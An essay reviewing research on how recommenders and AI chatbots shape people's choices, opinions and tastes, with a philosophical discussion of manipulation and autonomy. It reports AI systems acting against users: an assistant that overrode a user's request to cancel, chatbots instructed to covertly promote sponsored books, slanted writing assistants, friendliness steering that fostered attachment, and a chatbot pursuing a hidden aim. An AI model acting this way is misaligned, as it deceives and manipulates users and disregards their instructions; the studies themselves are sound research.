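*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's recommender the cleanest public case of reinforcement learning in a large working system. In the version Google researchers published in 2019, the software summarised a user's viewing history and chose from about a million videos. It was only one part of the recommender, so its effect on what people saw also depended on other software.

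Short-video companies have described similar systems. In *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), the reward for each recommendation is a weighted sum of responses such as viewing time, likes and shares. The engineers chose the weights by studying how each response related to the time people later spent in the app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system whose goal is to keep users coming back.

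Some systems with a long-term goal don't use full reinforcement learning. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu et al., 2024) describes a ranker that combines predictions of short-term behaviour to maximise long-term satisfaction, and leaves further reinforcement-learning techniques for future work.

"Long-term" reward can also mean the reward from a single session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares training on individual responses with training on the total reward from a session. The session-based system scored best on every estimate of long-term reward, although these estimates came from logged data rather than a live trial. Training of this kind gives a system no incentive to spend two weeks teaching someone to like jazz, because engagement in later sessions doesn't count towards the reward.

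Rewarding retention doesn't specifically reward changing people's tastes, although retention could be measured over a long enough period for such a change to affect it. People also return to an app out of habit, because their friends use it, or because its recommendations have improved.

A company could look for a reward for changing people by training two versions of its recommender on the same data, one to maximise immediate clicks and the other to maximise clicks over a long period. It would then record where the second version passes over items with a higher predicted click rate. Some of those choices would serve to gather information about the user, as in the opening stage of the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. For the rest, the company would still have to find out whether the later clicks came from a new taste, a new habit or a better estimate of an old taste.

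## Experiments with conversational AI

A ranked list influences people through its items and their order. A chatbot can also describe each option, argue for one over another, ask people what they want and adapt to their answers. Training on user feedback can lead a model to misuse these abilities with simulated users, and several experiments have tested how these abilities affect real people.

Answering questions may help people recognise tastes they already have. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), a language model interviewed people about images, and afterwards they reported a clearer understanding of their aesthetic preferences. These self-reports don't show whether that understanding was accurate, or whether the interview changed what people enjoyed.

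In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 chatbot that took one side. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. But people may call an argument persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings don't show that agreement helps a chatbot change anyone's mind.

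### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues for particular products. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they could keep it. The software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the others, and a reader who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

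Some readers used a search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it retrieved the five books that best matched the search, one of them sponsored. The researchers varied how the chatbot promoted the sponsored book.

Afterwards, readers said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were being promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of these guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

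| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

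With the search page, the share of readers who picked a sponsored book was statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share rose by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, which means that about a third of readers picked a sponsored book because of what the chatbot wrote.

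The transcripts suggest how this worked. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims, but its descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of other books and nearly always contained superlatives. It often linked the sponsored book to something the reader had mentioned. It also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and readers were most likely to pick the sponsored book when it did this. That is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used different ones with different readers.

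The share of readers who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat. But more than half of the readers who saw the labels still picked a sponsored book, twice the share with the neutral chatbot.

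### Why a changed choice leaves taste open

Most readers presumably hadn't read the books they were choosing among, so their choices depended on what they expected each book to be like. Much of their information came from the chatbot, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. The options were also close substitutes. A chatbot could persuade someone who asks for a Nordic crime novel to choose one of five over another without changing how much they like Nordic crime novels.

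Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much readers valued their choices. After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers argue that persuasion must have produced genuine conviction, because otherwise readers would have given up the sponsored books more readily.

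This is some evidence that the chatbot didn't leave people with books they disliked the look of. However, with about 400 readers in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than nine points. Most readers also preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, and in a pilot nearly everyone took two dollars over a book. So the chatbot was steering people between options that few of them valued highly, which is probably easier than changing a choice they care about.

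The researchers then explained the experiment, told readers which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three conditions with persuasion, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points with search. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. They may have resented the manipulation or realised that the chatbot's praise was poor evidence about the book, and neither reaction requires a change in what they enjoy reading.

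To test taste, the researchers would have had to ask people, after they had read the books, how much they enjoyed them and what they wanted to read next. But nobody received a book through the experiment. After collecting the data, the researchers discovered logistical problems and paid people the price of the book instead.

When an AI acts on someone's behalf, it can change what they do without changing what they want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people that tested an assistant that followed its impression of the user from earlier exchanges instead of the user's latest instruction. The user had asked to cancel an arrangement, but the assistant wrote a letter suspending it. Three-quarters of the people who got this letter sent it, and 11 of them still reported afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

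### Brand recommendations on the open web

Salvi and colleagues studied a single shopping session on a site they had built. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) looked at what people do after real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They work at Scrunch AI, whose panel members agreed to share their conversations and web browsing.

The study looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no interest in it online during the previous week. For each case, it compared the person's browsing in the week after the recommendation with their browsing in three earlier weeks.

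| Behaviour within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Increase (points) | Increase after a passing mention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

People who ask a chatbot about running watches would probably look at them anyway. Iannelli and Ai therefore also measured interest in rival brands that the same response left out. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points and each kind of visit by 0.3, so a general urge to shop can't explain most of the increase for the brands the response mentioned.

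The study still lacks random assignment. An assistant names a brand partly because it fits the needs the person described, and those needs might have led them to the brand anyway. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that they can't rule out an interest in the particular brand that arose during the conversation. They also don't disclose how many people the panel covers, and they observed no purchases. If the effect is real, it supports the consumption claim but not the taste claim.

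Researchers can learn even less from conversation records alone. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 purchase-related conversations from the database of Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI responses. In 52 of them, assistants suggested options or places to buy. Users wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 conversations, and none reported buying anything or giving up.

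Surveys give a more dramatic impression. Tannenbaum cites one in which 57.5% of American AI users said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. But a small effect per conversation can produce a large figure of this kind. If each conversation has a probability q of leading to a purchase, then over m independent conversations

probability of at least one purchase = 1 − (1 − q)^m

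With q at 1.7% and 50 conversations, this comes to about 58%.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can influence people by suggesting how to finish their sentences, without recommending anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

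People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains only part of this. People who wrote quickly followed the suggestions more, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the suggestions noticeably changed even the posts of people who took four to six minutes.

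The effect on opinions was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues estimated the shift at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

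People might have changed their minds simply because they read new arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two later experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, some people wrote about standardised testing in schools with suggestions that favoured it, while others read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing. The suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with those of people who had no assistance.

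One explanation is that people infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. Something similar may have happened to the students in Jack Brehm's experiment, who valued a toaster more after choosing it. But as Dolan reports, opinions also shifted among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. The suggestions may have influenced what these people wrote in their own words, or reading the suggestions while writing may have been enough to shift their opinions.

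The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. It measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so it could track how each person's opinions changed. Telling people that the assistant was biased, either beforehand or afterwards, didn't reduce the shift in their opinions. This resembles the weak effect of labels in the book experiment.

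Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted, and both concerned opinions on public policy rather than tastes. A comparable test of taste might have people write about an unfamiliar piece of music with an assistant that praises it, then play them other pieces in the same style weeks later.

### Liking and wanting

A longer trial measured something closer to taste. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing long after the game has stopped being fun.

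Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether conversations with AI can pull the two apart. They controlled how friendly a model was by changing its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes:

adjusted activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

The steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that corresponds to friendliness. At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed emotion and acted as if it were building a friendship. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues call the versions with a positive λ "relationship-seeking" and those with a negative λ "relationship-avoiding".

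The research involved 3,534 British adults in two trials. In one, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal and emotional matters or British politics.

At first, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of relationship-seeking AI, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation. The rest came from people finding relationship-avoiding AI more engaging over time, with ratings rising by 0.19 points per conversation. The rise resembles Robert Zajonc's experiments, in which people came to like things more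 after repeated exposure, although people may also have learned how to have better conversations with relationship-avoiding AI.

Several signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. People felt sadder about ending their conversations as the weeks passed, and this sadness grew faster with relationship-seeking AI. At the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking AI expressed a stronger desire for future AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100. Talking about emotional matters rather than politics raised that desire by 7.5 points.

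After the four weeks, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The share after a single conversation was about 28%, judging by the published odds ratio. Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but only the odds doubled.

Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether liking and wanting went up or down. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI. But they put everyone into one of four groups, presumably including people whose ratings had hardly changed.

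Relationship-seeking AI increased attachment but had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on one of loneliness and social contact. People felt somewhat better right after talking to it, but this effect faded. Those who discussed emotional matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. This comparison is weaker, though, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or short trial.

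The results are less stark than "wanting without liking" suggests. Ratings of relationship-seeking AI fell only about 3 points out of 100 in four weeks, and it was still the more engaging kind at the end. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The main comparison is between friendly and cold versions, so some of the difference in desire for companionship could come from cold versions putting people off.

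Even so, the trial shows why clicks and visits are an unreliable measure of taste. A company that recorded only how often people came back could mistake growing attachment for growing enjoyment. Ratings from single conversations capture the initial appeal but not the attachment that follows.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on such short-term ratings has made commercial chatbots friendlier. They used another model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a λ of about 0.5, while the friendliest version put people off. If they are right about the cause, companies' training rewarded immediate appeal and any lasting desire for AI companionship was a by-product, much as a myopic recommender can shift tastes without optimising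 for that.

### Whom people choose to confide in

People who come to want AI companionship more may have developed a new taste, or they may have learned what talking to an AI is like. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Across the two experiments with this design, 944 people remained in the analysis.

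Afterwards, people chose again for a future conversation. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 70.1% chose a chatbot, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more willing to choose it again.

The published group sizes allow a comparison with what the same people had wanted beforehand.

| Five-minute conversation with | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
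|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| A stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap therefore comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. Among those who talked to the chatbot, some switched from wanting a human to wanting an AI, but nearly as many switched the other way.

After talking to the chatbot, people also rated AI as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Those who talked to a stranger found humans much less judgmental than they had expected. Fear of judgment was one of the main reasons people had given for preferring AI, so this change in belief could explain much of the change in their choices.

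Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Participants answered the final questions at the end of the 28 days, so the trial doesn't show whether the shift would last through a month without the chatbot.

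*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that a flattering AI can affect how people experience one another. Becoming less satisfied with friends and family would be closer to a change in taste than most of the effects above, because it would change how much people enjoy something the AI doesn't supply.

### What happens when the AI is gone

A change in taste should last after the chatbot stops making suggestions. But no experiment published in 2026 appears to have given people AI recommendations for music, films, art or products and then measured what they enjoyed once they no longer had the AI.

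The shorter trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to such a test. A single conversation with relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later. People who used it for four weeks reported a stronger desire, but they answered at the end of that period, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

Researchers have tested how using AI affects people's skills and judgment afterward. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simulated medical images with advice from a supposed AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same kind of error without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used an AI mainly to get answers did worse on later tasks and gave up on them more often. In both experiments, researchers could score answers as right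 or wrong, which isn't possible with taste.

Newer models are also more capable than all those tested here. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the best models of the time. The five models in the book experiment were among the strongest available in early 2026. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five, but with only about 80 readers per model in each condition, they could have missed large ones. More capable models may be more persuasive, but developers could train them to refuse to promote products covertly, so the 61% figure isn't a reliable guide to what today's chatbots would do.

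### Comparison with ranking

In the book experiment, persuasion had a far larger effect than position. Chatbots are harder to compare with the recommenders and feeds in other experiments because the outcomes differ so much.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Recommended a film on MovieLens | Share of films watched rose from 1.2% to 3.2% |
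| Salvi and colleagues | Told a chatbot to promote certain books | Share choosing them was 61.2%, against 22.4% with search placement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switched on X's algorithm for seven weeks | Opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Gave people a slanted writing assistant for a few minutes | Opinions moved about 0.2 standard deviations |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Removed or added hostile posts on X for a week | Feelings towards the other party moved 2 to 2.5 points out of 100 |
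| Kirk and colleagues | Varied an AI's friendliness for four weeks | Desire for AI companionship differed by 5.8 points out of 100 |

How the effects in the first two rows compare depends on the scale. Both figures rose by a factor of about 2.7, but in percentage points the chatbot's effect was about 20 times as large, at 39 points against 2. Readers in the book experiment had to pick a book on the spot, while MovieLens users had hundreds of films to choose from and could ignore them all for months.

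Expressing the effects in standard deviations doesn't make them fully comparable, because a standard deviation reflects how much people's answers vary, which depends on the question and the group. The timing also differs. The writing assistant had its effect within minutes, and researchers measured it almost immediately, while X's algorithm had its effect over seven weeks of ordinary use.

The book experiment also tested a limited form of ranking. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that already matched the reader's request, so putting them first changed only their order. A recommender has more influence when it picks a few items out of millions and leaves the rest unseen, as does a chatbot when it suggests five books. The experiment didn't measure that influence.

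## When shaping a preference is discovery and when it is manipulation

An experiment can show that software changed what someone likes, but not whether the software's makers did anything wrong. All tastes have causes. The villagers who love chili grew up watching their parents enjoy it, and nobody accuses the parents of manipulation. So causing a taste isn't wrong in itself, even when a recommender does it.

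*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people form preferences partly through experience, tools, social contact and even the questions researchers ask them. It adds that schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want, which societies generally regard as part of the job.

Some influence on people is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every way of shaping them acceptable. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. One man takes the chance to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The shove is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, a feed has to put something first, but a company can still be at fault for how it chooses.

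In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks going to concerts and listening closely until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender starts showing many videos about its joys, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so any moral difference must lie in how they acquired it. Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, but Finley's is harder to judge.

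Discovery and manipulation can occur together, and a taste can change without either. In the sense used so far, people discover a taste when they learn that they enjoy something they would have enjoyed all along. Manipulation concerns how someone influenced them. If a chatbot lied about a novel winning a prize, a reader it fooled could still discover a love of the author's work. Daniel's enjoyment may have really changed, in which case he discovered nothing about his old tastes, but nobody manipulated him. *Recognising the importance of preference change* therefore distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation.

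*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why real changes in taste are harder for designers to handle. An AI system can aim to satisfy a fixed taste that a person hasn't yet discovered. But if her tastes can change, the system has no single target, and someone has to decide which changes it may bring about.

### Hidden influence

Many writers on digital technology think manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by thinking about what was affecting them.

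Susser and colleagues argue that people can correct for influences they know about. A customer who knows that a shop assistant earns a commission can discount the assistant's praise. If she doesn't know about the commission, she can't, and the assistant has partly made the decision for her. Being hidden also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes the acceptable alternatives. By this test, nutrition labels don't manipulate people, but a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level plausibly does. Susser and colleagues think the benefits might justify it.

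Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation isn't hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how companies target advertisements. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. In another example, Marianne is a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry. She still ends up resenting the media and the left more than before.

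Susser and colleagues suspect that open temptation and guilt trips are usually failed attempts at covert manipulation. That doesn't fit Zaire's case, because the advertisements affected her even though she understood them. Klenk also points out that their definition oddly makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then by their definition the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, although he did exactly what he would have done to a more gullible customer.

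Two experiments suggest that the effect of an influence depends on what people know about it. In the book experiment, more than half of the readers who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave some people much more information. In their experiment, 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some participants, the interface flagged manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants without the explanations.

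This fits the view of Susser and colleagues that people can resist an influence once they understand how it works. But the interface also included an explicit warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, so some people may simply have stopped trusting it. The two experiments also measured different things, choices between similar books in one and beliefs in the other.

An influence can be hidden without being manipulative. James Cutting's students presumably didn't realise that a few seconds of slides would make them like some paintings more, and people can come to like a song on the radio without noticing why. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation excludes these cases because it also requires an intention and an exploited weakness. That makes it less clear how to classify a recommender, which may have no intentions.

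### Faulty judgement and good taste

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy Coke without thinking about it. But most real manipulation doesn't literally bypass reason. A guilt trip, for example, works by giving its target something to think about. The idea could be broadened to cover any influence that doesn't work by reasoning, but then it would include dressing well for a job interview and most of what makes people like music.

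On Noggle's own account, manipulation misdirects people's judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. This helps explain what was wrong with the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, which drew readers' attention to the wrong things even when its descriptions were true.

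Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't fooling anyone. In 2025 Noggle therefore broadened his theory, arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake and that people who give in to pressure mistakenly act against their own better judgement. Some probably do, but a tired parent who buys the phone for a quiet evening may have made a sensible choice.

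Noggle's theory is also hard to apply to tastes. Someone can be wrong that a novel won a prize, but it isn't clear what would make their enjoyment of the novel a mistake. If nothing could, the theory applies to lies that someone tells to create a taste, but not to the taste itself.

David Hume and John Stuart Mill both thought that some tastes are better than others. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good but tastes slightly of leather, and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Hume's standard in art was the joint verdict of good critics, who have fine perception, practice, wide experience for comparison and no prejudice. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed a similar test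 for pleasures. The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer.

If they are right, a recommender that slowly leads someone to appreciate difficult music may improve her taste. A recommender could also do her a disservice by dulling her taste, even if she enjoyed everything it offered.

A sceptic can reply that experienced judges are a biased sample. People who hate their first few operas rarely see many more, so most people with long experience of opera liked it early on. Experience can also create the preference it is supposed to justify, as seeing Cutting's slides apparently did. Agreement among critics might therefore reflect what they have all seen many times.

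The experiment in which students came to like Thomas Kinkade's paintings less is some evidence that exposure doesn't increase people's liking for everything equally. Hume's wine tasters had a better check, because anyone could see the key in the barrel. Music offers a partial equivalent. Listeners who trained themselves to hear the separate pitches in a chord found the chord less dissonant, so their change in taste came with a measurable gain in perception, unlike that of people who have merely seen a logo a hundred times. This gain doesn't prove that the listeners now enjoy better music, but it is a reason to think well of how their taste changed.

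### Indifference to reasons, and whose interests count

Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's attitude to reasons. Someone acts manipulatively if

1. they aim to make a person do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. they don't care whether the method shows the person any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he changed the word to "indifference" because successful manipulators are often very careful. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because she has learned that arguments win elections. She doesn't lie or bypass anyone's reason, but she would switch to any other method that worked better. Klenk thinks YouTube's "watch next" system is indifferent in the same way. Its function is to keep people watching,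 and it chooses videos without regard to whether they give people any reason to watch.

This definition works for software because it requires a function but no human intention. It also covers Zaire and Marianne, but it may cover too much. Collaborative filtering picks a song because similar people played it, so it is indifferent to reasons even when it finds a song the listener will love for the rest of her life. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many systems as manipulative. He also doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents of small children often have to use whatever works.

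His definition covers why a system chose its method but not what the method reveals. That omission is important for tastes because the best reason to like a song is how it sounds, and playing the song reveals that, whatever led the software to choose it. A chatbot's praise of a book is different because it takes the place of reading the book.

Another possibility is that influence becomes manipulation when it serves the influencer at the other person's expense. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked advertising for manipulating what consumers want, and compared its target to a man whose demons make him crave silk shirts, chamber pots and orange squash. The legal scholar Ryan Calo calls the digital version "nudging for profit".

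A profit motive is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove manipulation. An assistant in a record shop might play someone a record purely for the commission, and the customer might love it. People can also manipulate someone for her own good. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say that Irving did the right thing but that an honest way would have been better. Tonya's interests affect how we judge what Irving did, but it is still manipulation.

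### Asking the person afterwards

Someone who would rather not rely on outsiders to decide what counts as good taste, a good reason or a person's interests could ask the person herself. The philosopher John Christman turned this idea into a theory of autonomy in 1991. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes him, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

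1. She didn't resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Elsa fails the second condition because of the drugs and the pressure. Finley would probably pass if a full account of what the recommender did raised no objection.

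But resistance at the time is an unreliable sign of manipulation. Suppose a girl hates her piano lessons and resists every attempt to make her like Bach. At thirty she loves Bach and is grateful to her teacher. Because she resisted, her love of Bach isn't autonomous by Christman's first condition. It would count as autonomous if we asked only whether she approves of it now.

A person's current approval of a changed preference is unreliable too, because whatever changed the preference may also have produced the approval. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour to explore this problem. He calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what they can get without their noticing. If we judge the fox's situation by whether he has what he wants, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm.

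If a streaming service stops offering jazz to a jazz lover, after a year he could come to think jazz is overrated. He could then sincerely say in a survey that he is satisfied with his recommendations. Conditioning could work in the same way. If a companion app makes someone find her friends tiresome, it also gives her a reason to approve of spending her evenings with the app.

It helps to tell people how a preference formed before asking them about it, since they often don't know. Colburn argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because their explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has them. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. But someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, knows what she is doing and has chosen her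 preferences for herself.

However, people would keep some of their new tastes even after learning how they were formed. The former jazz lover might learn that the service had dropped jazz and not mind, because jazz now bores him. Unlike the fox, who is wrong about the grapes, he is right about what he enjoys.

Luc Bovens suggests another difference in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992). Deliberate self-training leaves people with preferences that fit together, whereas sour grapes doesn't. One possible check, then, is to look for conflicting attitudes. If someone says that she prefers her chatbot to her friends but envies people who go out with theirs, her approval deserves less weight. But a very thorough process would also remove the envy, leaving no conflict to find.

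Adaptation isn't always bad, either. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) disputes Elster's view that adjusting desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy and rationality. If a jazz fan moves to a town with no jazz club and comes to prefer the local choir, his judgement may still be sound.

### Asking first

If approval after the change is suspect, a company could ask for consent beforehand, but people often can't know what they would be agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a woman who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have become vampires say they love it, but they now judge by a vampire's standards. She can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and becoming one will change what she cares about. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, are similar.

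Acquiring a taste for jazz is a much smaller change, but Daniel faces a mild version of the same problem. While jazz still bores him, he can't know what it would be like to love it, so he could never agree to the change if he first had to understand the result.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes how people overcome this problem. Someone who takes a music appreciation class wants to value music more fully than she yet can. Callard says that the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial and provisional grasp of the good she hopes to appreciate. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something is a proleptic reason. It lets him consent to the attempt without knowing the result, and he can check along the way whether it seems worthwhile.

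A recommender could ask users to consent to having their preferences shaped. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a user could meaningfully ask a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics. A music service could likewise offer a month of jazz to a user who wants to develop a taste for it.

Still, requiring a request before every influence would be too strict. Finley never asked to like jazz, and neither does anyone who falls in love with a song on the radio. Such a rule would prevent most happy accidents of this kind. It seems more reasonable to require clearer consent when the likely change is large or hard to reverse. Playing someone an unfamiliar song needs almost no consent, but making someone emotionally attached to a product needs much more.

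It also matters whether people can stop. Ammann thinks this is part of what separates Daniel from Elsa, since Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Some companies deliberately make leaving difficult. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* describes the "roach motel", a design that makes it hard to cancel a subscription. It takes advantage of users' habits without deceiving them or removing their options.

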